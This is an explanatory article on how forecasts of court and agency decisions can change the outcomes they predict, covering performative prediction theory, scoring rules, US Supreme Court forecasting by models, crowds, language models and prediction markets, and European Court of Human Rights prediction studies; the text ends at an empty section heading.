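# Forecasts of court and agency decisions, and how they change what they predict

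## How a forecast can change the decision it forecasts

A forecast of an official decision estimates how likely a court or public agency is to decide a particular way. The decision might be a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs, a patent examiner's answer to an application or a regulator's verdict on a new drug. Lawyers have long made such forecasts for their clients. Statistical models, betting markets and AI systems now produce them too, and more people see them.

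Many of the people who see a forecast have some power over the case. A company that learns its application will probably fail can rewrite it, withdraw it or take it elsewhere. An agency can change its rules if it learns that outsiders can predict its rulings. A forecast that changes the probability of the event it forecasts is called a *performative forecast*. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes statements like "I promise", because saying the words makes the promise (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

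The link between law and prediction is much older than the software. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law*, defined law as the "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He reasoned that courts command the force of the state, so people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk meeting that force. For Holmes, a legal duty is a prediction that a court's judgment will make a person suffer for doing or omitting certain things. He also noted that clients want this advice partly to keep out of court. If the advice works, the judgment the lawyer warned of never happens, so some of the most useful forecasts don't appear in the law reports.

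Much of this trade is now called litigation analytics, which Legaltech Hub's *Litigation Analytics* describes as the analysis of docket data, such as judges' past rulings, settlement amounts and the records of opposing lawyers, to plan a lawsuit. One vendor, Pre/Dicta, uses about 120 data points, including where a judge went to law school and the judge's net worth, according to Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023). LawNext (2025) reported that by August 2025 Pre/Dicta's software could forecast, from the day a plaintiff files, whether the case would be appealed and how the appeal would end. A subscriber can use such a forecast without the other side or the judge learning of it, whereas prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, show their odds publicly.

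### Three routes from forecast to outcome

**Parties change what they file.** A low forecast gives an applicant a reason to add evidence, narrow a request or try another argument, and some patent applicants draft with a particular kind of examiner in mind. The new draft may improve the case on points the decision-maker cares about, which raises its actual chance of success. Or it may change only the features that the forecasting model uses. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict how well a pupil will do. The purchase raises the forecast without making the pupil any better prepared. In legal filings, real improvements are hard to tell apart from changes that only raise the forecast, because the judge reads the same document that the software analyses.

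A forecast can lead parties to settle, withdraw, sue in another court or wait, which changes whether, where or when their case is decided. Suppose 50 plaintiffs each have an 80% chance of winning at trial and another 50 each have a 20% chance. If all of them go to trial, about half will win. If a forecast persuades the 50 plaintiffs with weak cases to settle, about 80% of the rest will win, even though no plaintiff's chance of winning at trial has changed. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between the cases that reach a decision and all the cases that could have reached one. Axios suggested that widespread forecasting could have this effect, especially among plaintiffs' lawyers who earn a share of the winnings, and could send disputes to other forums, but it offered no measurements.

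**The decision-maker may change the ruling or the rules.** A judge or official who sees a forecast may lean towards the predicted outcome or resist it to show independence. An institution can also respond to forecasting in general, by rewriting a test whose results outsiders have learned to predict or by restricting the data they use.

The litigation over President Trump's emergency tariffs shows traces of such reactions and how hard they are to prove. After the Supreme Court heard argument in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi cut the government's chance of winning by 20 points, to 25%, according to Fox Business' *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%*. Investors were already buying importers' claims to possible refunds at quoted prices of about 10 to 25 cents on the dollar, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Tariff Trades Show Wall Street Doubt Over Refund Payouts*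 (2025). The law firm Orrick warned clients in *What the Supreme Court Oral Arguments Mean for Tariff Payers* (2025) that those prices might rise if the market thought the argument had gone well for the challengers. Fortune (2026) reported that Costco sued in December to preserve its refund rights in case the Court struck the tariffs down. By early January more than 1,000 retailers had sued and the markets put the odds of a government defeat at 70%, according to Semafor's *Costco stays silent on tariff refunds as Supreme Court ruling looms* (2026).

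A customs deadline may also explain why so many importers sued. Once the customs agency declares the amount owed on a shipment final, the importer has only 180 days to challenge it, so a careful company had reason to sue whatever the odds were. None of these accounts separates the effect of the odds from the effect of the deadline, or offers evidence that the odds swayed the justices.

The routes also harm a forecasting model in different ways. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish a *covariate shift*, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case's features and its outcome stays the same, from a *concept shift*, in which that relation changes. Plaintiffs who settle weak cases mostly produce a covariate shift, and a model that predicts from the merits of each case may stay accurate. An agency that rewrites its approval test produces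 a concept shift, so the patterns a model learned from older decisions may no longer hold.

### Self-fulfilling, self-negating and inert forecasts

A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if people's knowledge of it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and *self-negating* if that knowledge makes the outcome less likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. When a model puts a patient's risk of death very high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. When a model puts a discharged patient's risk of readmission high, the hospital may arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well.

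Legal forecasts can also help cause the outcome they predict or help prevent it. A plaintiff who hears that the chance of winning is 20% might stop paying for expert witnesses and lose for lack of evidence, or might hire a better lawyer and win. Knowing that a forecast affects the plaintiff's choices is therefore not enough to tell which effect it will have. That requires evidence of what people do after receiving low forecasts.

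A forecast is *inert* if it does not change the probability of the outcome. A prediction in a sealed envelope is inert, and so is a public one that reaches only people who cannot affect the case, or that arrives after the last brief is filed and is ignored by the judge. A forecast may also look inert because reactions to it cancel out, as when the likely loser and the likely winner both work harder. An observer who sees only the final win rate could not tell this apart from a situation in which nobody reacted.

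### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

The usual ways of scoring forecasts help show how these effects change a forecaster's record. Suppose a court hears 20 appeals and affirms the lower court in 14. The *base rate* of affirmance, the share of cases that ended that way, is 70%. Anyone who knows the base rate of past cases can forecast a 70% chance of affirmance every time without reading the briefs, so a useful forecaster has to do better.

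*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, among the cases given probability $v$, the event happens a fraction $v$ of the time. The *Brier score* is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

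Of the 20 appeals, the court affirmed nine of the ten that looked easy and five of the ten that looked hard.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the easy ten | Forecast for the hard ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Calibrated and informed | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 100% | 20% | 0.22 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but tells clients nothing specific about their own appeals. The overconfident forecaster separates easy appeals from hard ones as well as the informed forecaster does, but scores worse than the base rate because squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. All three scores rest on the assumption that publishing a forecast did not change how the court decided the 20 appeals.

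### Can a public forecast still come true?

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would invalidate itself by causing activity that changed the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), which distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can alter them, and asked when a public prediction would still come true. They worked with market prices. Herbert Simon's paper of the same year considered election forecasts, which may lead voters to switch to the predicted winner or to the underdog. In their core argument, $p$ is the published forecast and $R(p)$ is the rate that results once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if $R(p)=p$. Rates lie between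 0 and 1, so the result cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. The gap $R(p)-p$ is therefore at least zero when $p=0$ and at most zero when $p=1$. If $R$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, the gap must be zero for at least one value of $p$ from 0 to 1. A forecaster who publishes that value will be right even after people react to it.

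Suppose an agency's approval rate is $0.9-0.5p$ when the published forecast is $p$, perhaps because applicants prepare less carefully when they expect success. A forecast of 0 would yield 90% approvals, and a forecast of 1 would yield 40%. The forecast comes true only when $p=0.9-0.5p$, which gives $p=0.6$.

A forecaster who has never heard of this argument can still get there. Suppose the forecaster's model starts at 0.4, and each round the forecaster refits it to the latest approvals and publishes the new figure:

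- Under a forecast of 0.4 the agency approves 70%, so the next forecast is 0.7.
- Under 0.7 it approves 55%, so the next is 0.55.
- Under 0.55 it approves 62.5%, so the next is 0.625.

The next forecast is 0.5875. Each forecast is half as far from 0.6 as the one before, and on the opposite side, so the forecasts converge on 0.6.

This works because the response is mild. If the approval rate is $1.2-p$ instead, the forecast that comes true is also 0.6, but a model that starts at 0.4 alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. With a steeper response of $1.5-1.5p$, cut off at 0 and 1, the forecast that comes true is again 0.6, but the published series runs 0.4, 0.9, 0.15, 1, 0, 1, 0. The forecaster is wrong every round and might well conclude that the agency is erratic, although the agency is following a simple, fixed rule. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards each new approval rate, the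 series settles at 0.6.

The 1954 argument establishes that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that anyone will find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to compute the right number in advance, a forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the right number depends on how much they believe it. In the agency example, if only half of the applicants paid attention, the response would be flatter and 0.6 would no longer be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

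Continuity is also an assumption, and it can fail because the law has many thresholds. If an agency approved everything when the published forecast chance of approval was below one half, and refused everything when it was one half or more, no single forecast would be correct. Perdomo has proved, however, that suitably randomised forecasts can be calibrated even when the response jumps. Few agencies would behave this way, but a company with a fixed policy of settling every case above a certain forecast risk of losing could still make the response jump.

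### The framework of performative prediction

The 1954 papers dealt with one public number about a market or an election, but court and agency forecasters usually have a model that assigns each case its own probability. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops the theory for that situation. Here $\theta$ denotes the model's settings, $Z$ is a case together with its outcome, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's error on that case, such as the squared error used in the Brier score.

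Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*,

$$\theta \mapsto \mathcal{D}(\theta),$$

which gives, for each model that someone might put into use, the cases and outcomes that would then arise. Rewritten filings, settlements and altered rulings can all enter through this map.

The *performative risk* of a model is

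$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

its average error on the cases that its own use produces. The settings $\theta$ appear twice, since they fix both the forecasts and the world that the forecasts meet.

A model $\theta_{PS}$ is *performatively stable* if

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

meaning that no alternative does better on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ has produced. Someone who refits the model to those data gets the same model back.

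A model $\theta_{PO}$ is *performatively optimal* if

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

meaning that it has the lowest error when one judges each model on the data its own use would produce.

The stable model is generally not the one with the best score. For the agency that approves at a rate of $0.9-0.5p$, the stable forecast is 0.6, which is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A forecast of 0.575 gets the lowest possible score, 0.23875, but it is slightly too low, because applicants who read 57.5% prepare a little better and 61.25% of them succeed. The forecaster gains because understating the chance pushes the approval rate further from an even split, and lopsided outcomes are easier to forecast.

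Perdomo and colleagues give the self-fulfilling example of a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. The example carries over to lawsuits. Suppose half the cases are strong and half are weak, and with no forecast plaintiffs would win 70% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones. Suppose also that a forecast above 50% raises the plaintiffs' win rate, and one below 50% lowers it, by one fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable model then forecasts 75% for the strong cases, and plaintiffs win 75% of them. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and plaintiffs win 77%. Its probabilities are exaggerated, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. In both examples, the miscalibrated forecaster scores slightly better.

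Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between *learning* and *steering*. A forecaster can lower its error by understanding current cases better (learning) or by moving the world towards cases that are easier to forecast (steering). A lower error does not show which one happened. Steering may be ordinary business for a shop that recommends films, but it is harder to accept when the forecasts are about whether people win their lawsuits.

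Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if the reaction to the forecast is weak enough. They measure the strength of the reaction by a number $\varepsilon$, where the distributions produced by two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the models. Refitting converges whenever $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error function curves around its minimum and $\beta$ measures how fast its slope can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error on a single published number, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The agency with the mild response has $\varepsilon=0.5$, so its forecaster's error halved each round. The responses that never settled had $\varepsilon$ of 1 and 1.5. Under somewhat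 different conditions, a weak reaction also keeps every stable model close to every optimal one, so a forecaster who keeps refitting may do nearly as well as possible.

The strength of the reaction to a forecast in any actual court or agency has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theory. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records but simulated how loan applicants would respond. Repeatedly refitting the model converged within a few rounds when the simulated response was weak and failed to converge when it was strong.

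Even with plenty of real data, a forecaster could check stability much more easily than optimality. Checking stability requires only the cases that arose under the current model. The forecaster fits the best model to those cases and sees whether it beats the one in use. Checking optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, requires comparing the current model with how each alternative model would have done on the cases its own use would have produced, and nobody has observed those cases.

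The basic framework also assumes that using a given model always leads to the same distribution of cases, regardless of what happened earlier. This is a fair approximation when applicants react to forecasts but the rules stay the same. The assumption fails when an agency rewrites its rules because of a forecast, since a forecaster who goes back to last year's model will still face this year's rules.

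## The US Supreme Court and its forecasters

The Supreme Court of the United States is probably the court least likely to change its rulings in response to published forecasts. Its justices hold office for life and choose their own cases, so they have little reason to care what forecasters expect. Forecasters have also followed the Court for decades, so it is a useful comparison for courts and agencies where people have more reason to react to forecasts.

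Each year thousands of losing parties ask the Court to hear an appeal. The party that asks is the petitioner, and its opponent is the respondent. The Court takes a case if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it. The justices then read written briefs, question the lawyers at a public oral argument and rule weeks or months later. A term opens in October and ends the following summer, and in recent years the Court has decided 50 to 60 argued cases per term. Most forecasters try to predict whether the Court will affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

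Always guessing "reverse" works well, because the justices usually take a case to correct a mistake. The legal analyst Adam Feldman (2026) puts the petitioners' historical win rate at 66% or more, so a forecaster who is right two times in three may be no more accurate than someone who always guesses "reverse".

### The 2002 contest

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts for the term that opened in October 2002. The model and the experts both forecast every argued case before oral argument. The same team described the method in a shorter article, *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004).

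The model used six facts about each case:

- the federal circuit (the regional group of courts) that the appeal came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer or an injured person
- the type of respondent
- whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or a conservative direction
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

The team fitted the model to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. The model consisted of eleven classification trees, which are flow charts of simple questions. One tree predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal, and another predicted whether it would be unanimously conservative. If both answers were no, or both were yes, nine more trees each predicted one justice's vote, and the majority of those votes became the forecast.

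The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor shows how crude this was. In 2003 the Court decided two challenges to affirmative action in university admissions, one about a law school and the other about undergraduates. The tree predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse both lower-court rulings simply because they counted as liberal. It could not have distinguished the two cases using the six facts, and its prediction was right for the undergraduate case but wrong for the law school case.

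The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. They forecast cases in their own fields and could use any information they liked. The model predicted 75.0% of 68 cases correctly, while 59.1% of the experts' 171 individual forecasts were correct. The experts were slightly better at predicting the votes of individual justices, at 67.9% against the model's 66.7%. Martin and colleagues think the experts did worse on outcomes mainly because they were bad at predicting the votes of O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. The experts did better on technical disputes about the powers of courts. In one of these, *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

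The model's lead over the experts is less secure than it looks. The experts score 65.6% if their majority view on each case counts as one forecast and ties are left out, and chance could explain the remaining gap with the model's 75%. With only 68 cases, chance could also shift the model's score by about ten points either way, so 75% is not clearly better than the usual rate of reversal. The team posted every forecast online before argument, but a programming error made the first postings differ from the model's predictions, so the 75% is based on the corrected forecasts.

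### Longer records and larger crowds

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, tested a model on the Court's decisions from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. They predicted each term after training the model only on earlier terms. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 decisions and 71.9% of about 240,000 votes by individual justices.

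How good that is depends on the comparison. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right 63% of the time over the last 35 of those terms, but only about 40% of the time over the two centuries, because the Court used to affirm much more often. Katz and colleagues therefore preferred a tougher rule, guessing whichever outcome had been most common over the previous ten terms. That rule got 67.5% of decisions right, helped by their choosing the ten-term window with hindsight. The random forest beat it by 2.7 points on decisions, but lost ground against both rules after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005, the period that matters to a client today.

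Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, found much the same weakness. Always guessing that the petitioner wins gets 68% of cases since 2000 right. Their model got only 60.6% right using facts about the case alone, and 74.0% once they added data from the transcripts of oral argument. The 74.0% may be a little high, because they split the cases at random for testing, so the model could train on later cases than the ones it predicted. Still, most of the improvement a forecaster can make on the base rate seems to come from what the justices say at oral argument.

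FantasySCOTUS is a free online league, launched in 2009, whose players predict how each justice will vote. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed forecasts by more than 7,000 players on 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms. Its best-known result, 80.8% accuracy on case outcomes, came from the most accurate of 277,201 formulas for combining the players' forecasts. That formula gave the most weight to players with good records. Each formula ranked players using only past results, but nobody could have known in 2011 which formula would be most accurate. A simple majority of players got 66.4%, barely above the 64.6% for always guessing "reverse". The average formula beat always guessing "reverse" by 9.5 points, so it was about 74% accurate, which is probably a fairer estimate of what the crowd could do.

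The players also had an advantage over the experts of 2002, who made their forecasts without hearing oral argument. The players could revise theirs until the midnight before a ruling, long after the argument.

### Language models

In *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026), a language model finally matches the crowd, at least on one measure. Stiglitz further trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots, on lower-court rulings, briefs and argument transcripts from Supreme Court cases since 2010. The model forecast each case as it stood at the end of oral argument. Stiglitz left out press commentary. Katz and colleagues had used the time the Court took to decide, but Stiglitz left that out too, because a long delay suggests a divided Court and so reveals part of the answer.

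| 2024 term | Cases right | Votes right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% | 80% |

The model could be better at cases and worse at votes because, as Feldman points out, these are different tasks. If a forecaster predicts a 5–4 reversal and the Court reverses 9–0, the forecaster gets the outcome right but four of the nine votes wrong. If the Court reverses 5–4 and the forecaster misplaces only the deciding justice, eight votes are right but the outcome is wrong. The model's six-point lead on outcomes amounts to about three cases in a term of 50 to 60.

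Stiglitz found that cases about the powers of courts were among the easiest to predict for a model given the briefs. This is consistent with the 2002 contest, in which the experts beat the six-fact model on those cases.

The 2024 rulings were already public when Stiglitz ran this test, although the model had trained only on earlier terms. Stiglitz now also runs the model on pending cases. General-purpose models can do about as well without special training. Stiglitz reports that Haim and colleagues prompted such models to predict cases from the 2023 term and got 76% to 82% right, slightly below the crowd's accuracy that year.

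The 2025 term offers a safer test because several capable models were released before it opened and could not have learned its rulings in training. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of that term. They concluded that the usual accuracy scores overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual votes came from the justices' usual ideological alignment, which a forecaster can exploit without understanding the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds. Newer models have since replaced all four and may not share this fault.

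Some people now publish AI forecasts before a ruling, so the forecasts cannot benefit from hindsight. In 2026 the National Law Review printed predictions from three commercial legal AI products for *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of phone location data, while the justices were still deliberating. All three predicted reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Someone who always guesses "reverse" would also have predicted reversal, so a single case like this cannot show whether the products add anything. A whole term is more informative. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete against language models run by *The Economist* in forecasting pending cases.

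Researchers also give language models decided cases for purposes other than forecasting, and the results are easy to mistake for forecasts. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told 43 models to act as a justice and vote in cases decided between 2006 and 2026. They wanted to place the models on the same ideological scale as the real justices, so a "wrong" vote only indicated different politics. In *Blind Judgement* (2023), which comes closer to forecasting, Hamilton trained nine small models, each on one justice's opinions, and the simulated court did better than chance on 96 real cases.

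In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models the facts and central question of 110 divided cases, and the models sided with the Court's majority about 91% of the time. The Court had decided all of these cases by June 2025, and the models may well have read the rulings in training, so the 91% does not count as a forecasting record. Zheng and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could work out a particular justice's answer from a profile of that justice's legal philosophy, with the name withheld. The models averaged 62% on that task, where ignoring the profile would score 50%.

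### A market on the tariff case

The largest prediction market on a Supreme Court case so far was on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the case about the emergency tariffs. Polymarket and Kalshi opened trading on September 2, 2025, and traders staked more than $10 million.

| Date | Market's chance of a government win |
|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Mostly 40–50% on Polymarket, sometimes in the 30s on Kalshi |
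| Morning of oral argument, November 5 | About 40% |
| While the government's lawyer was speaking | As low as 18% |
| After the argument | About 25% |
| January 2026 | Up to the mid-30s, then down again |
| February 2026 | The Court rules against the government |

The market favored the correct outcome throughout, and more strongly after the argument. A final forecast of 25% has a squared error of 0.06, against 0.16 for 40%. But the government would also usually lose if its true chance of winning were 10% or 40%, so a single ruling provides almost no evidence about calibration. Measuring calibration would require scoring many such markets, and most Supreme Court cases attract far less money than this one.

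The timing of the price moves is more informative than the result. The odds changed little when each side filed its main brief, but they moved within minutes of the justices' questions. Traders were clearly getting information from the Court, but it is much harder to tell whether any went the other way.

### Do the forecasts change anything?

Forecasts might change which disputes reach the Court. Martin and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a good enough model would help litigants decide whether to press an appeal or settle, but they did not test this. Their suggestion is consistent with a 1984 theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued that parties tend to settle lopsided disputes, which leaves the courts with cases that could go either way.

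Win rates alone cannot test that theory, because a 50% win rate could come from an even mix of sure winners and sure losers. Stiglitz used the model's probabilities instead. In the 2024 term, most predicted chances of reversal were a little above 50%, and few petitioners looked certain to lose. The selection effect would produce this pattern, but so could lawyers' ordinary judgment, without any published forecast. The justices' choice of cases also complicates the test, because even if forecasts deterred some petitioners, the Court would still have thousands of petitions to pick from.

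Parties can also settle after the Court has agreed to hear their case. FantasySCOTUS players made thousands of predictions on cases that the parties then settled or the Court dismissed. Katz and colleagues reasonably left these cases out of their crowd study because there was no ruling to score. But if the predictions helped persuade a party to settle, the evidence would be among the excluded cases. They did not check whether the parties had seen the predictions.

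Lawyers are already using AI to prepare for argument, and this may be the most plausible way for a forecast to affect a ruling. Neal Katyal, who argued against the tariffs before the Court, has said that an AI system "predicted the contours of the very argument I would face". According to Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026), researchers have since built a way to test such claims. They give a language model the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and ask it to predict what a particular justice will say next. Their 20 measures cover how realistic the questions are and how useful they would be for practice, but not whether lawyers who practise this way win more often.

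Stiglitz trained one version of the model with argument transcripts and another without. The transcripts helped a lot in predicting Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor, but hardly at all with Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. Good advocacy may sway Jackson and Sotomayor, or their questions may only reveal views they already held when the argument began. In the second case, the transcripts would still help forecasters, but better preparation by the lawyers wouldn't change the justices' votes.

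The justices could certainly find the forecasts if they wanted to, since the odds on the tariff case were in the news. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Justice Alito* (2026) that Alito asked a lawyer, "do you think we should ask Claude to decide this case?", referring to Anthropic's AI model. The question shows only that he has heard of Claude. None of the forecasting studies measured whether a forecast had changed a justice's vote.

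Justices have little obvious reason to respond to forecasts. Alito learns nothing new from a forecast of his own vote. A forecast of the other eight votes might interest him more, because justices sometimes adjust their positions to keep a coalition together. But they meet in private soon after argument and tell one another how they mean to vote, and from then on they have better information than any market can provide. A justice who worries about looking predictable could still react against the forecasts, and that would be hard to detect from the public record of votes.

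The Court could also make itself harder to predict. Stiglitz points out that courts control much of the data that forecasters need. They can issue unsigned opinions, for instance, or stop publishing dissents. So far this is a proposal. In the one actual change Stiglitz describes, the federal appeals court in Washington made forecasting easier by announcing earlier which judges would hear a case.

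If forecasts have almost no effect on rulings, the response $R(p)$ in the 1954 argument is nearly flat, and the Court reverses about as often whatever forecasters publish. A forecaster who refits a model then doesn't need to adjust for the effects of earlier forecasts, and can't influence the Court with new ones. Accuracy can still fall for other reasons. The random forest got worse relative to simple rules under Chief Justice Roberts, and Katz and colleagues could not say whether the Court had changed systematically. So when a forecasting model starts to fail at an agency where people do react to it, their reactions are only one possible cause.

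People outside the Court have strong reasons to act before a ruling. Kaufman and colleagues mention the thousands of same-sex couples who married during the ten months the justices were considering a major marriage case. These couples did not know whether the federal government would recognise their marriages, so a good forecast would have been useful to them.

If forecasts prompted any of the importers' refund suits, those suits could in principle have affected the tariff case. Every importer that preserved its claim added to the refunds the government might owe if it lost, and a justice might hesitate to order a very large and messy repayment. Confidence that the Court would strike down the tariffs could therefore have made that outcome slightly less likely. This is only a possibility. The justices' questions are the obvious explanation for the fall in the odds on the day of argument, and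 the Court ruled against the government anyway.

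## The European Court of Human Rights and predictions made from finished judgments

The US Supreme Court publishes the parties' briefs and the transcript of the argument before it rules, and forecasters can read them. Many other courts publish little before the judgment, so researchers who want to predict those courts' decisions with software tend to use the text of old judgments. The best-known example concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which since 1959 has heard complaints, nearly all from individuals, that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

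### How a model reached 79%

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, collected 584 of the Court's judgments in English. The judgments concerned Article 3 of the Convention (the prohibition of torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trials) and Article 8 (private and family life). The Court finds a violation far more often than not, so the researchers balanced the two outcomes by keeping every case from the smaller group and drawing an equal number at random from the larger one.

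The researchers deleted the part of each judgment that announces the result. From the remaining text, they took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words for each article and measured how often each sequence appeared in each case. They also grouped sequences that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". They then trained a *support vector machine*, which gives each sequence or topic a weight, chosen to leave the widest gap between cases with a violation and cases without one. To classify a case, it multiplies each frequency by its weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "violation".

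The researchers trained the model on nine tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth and repeated this until every case had been tested once. The best version combined the topics with the "circumstances" section, where the Court recounts the events behind the complaint. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The 50% comes from the balancing. *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) used 14,910 of the Court's cases, 81.55% of which ended in a violation. Always guessing "violation" would be right more often on those cases than a model that was right 79% of the time about both kinds of case. A balanced test is a fair way to find out whether the text contains any information about the outcome, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model would be right in practice.

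There is also a large selection effect. In 2015 the Court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits. It does not publish the rejected applications, so the model could not learn from them, although rejection is by far the most likely outcome for a new application.

### Facts written after the decision

Even on a realistic mix of cases, the 79% would not measure how well the model forecasts, because the Court writes the circumstances section as part of the judgment, when it already knows the result. Suppose a prisoner complains about an overcrowded cell, and the government answers that he spent most of each day outside it. Judges have a reason to describe those hours in detail if they find no violation, but may mention them only briefly if they find one. A model can pick up this difference, but neither description would have been available before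 the ruling.

This is *hindsight leakage*, where a supposed forecast uses information that existed only once the decision was known. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) gives an example from medicine, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already diagnosed sepsis. A language model has a similar advantage if its training data included text about the ruling it is asked to predict.

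Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that they had no access to the applications themselves and used the Court's account of the facts as a "crude" stand-in. They thought it might be adequate because the Court usually takes its facts from national courts and has to sound impartial, and because the parties seldom dispute the facts by that stage. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, replied that none of this shows how far the Court's choice of facts favours its conclusion. They compared the study to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate.

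Some versions of the model had a cruder leak, because they were also given the Court's legal reasoning. In *Palau-Martinez v. France*, for instance, that part of the judgment includes the words "The Court has found a violation". This probably added little to the 79%. *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Medvedeva and colleagues, 2020) left the reasoning out, used more cases and still got 77% for the same three articles. Many researchers also removed the verdicts from the text, although Kapoor and colleagues blame the field's inflated scores on verdicts left in. Filtering the text can't remove the subtler leak, which is in how the Court describes the facts.

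### Three tasks called prediction

Part of the confusion is over a word. In machine learning, a model "predicts" whenever it labels an example it hasn't seen, even if the event happened years ago. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, proposed separate names for the tasks that researchers had been lumping together:

- *Outcome identification* is finding the verdict in the text of a judgment, which helps someone who has thousands of judgments to index.
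- *Outcome-based judgement categorisation* is sorting finished judgments by result using other parts of the text, such as the facts.
- *Outcome forecasting* is predicting a decision from material that existed before the court made it.

Steging and colleagues class the 2016 study as identification, because its inputs included the court's reasoning. The version that used only the circumstances section looks more like categorisation, and neither identification nor categorisation is forecasting.

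### Older cases, newer cases and judges' names

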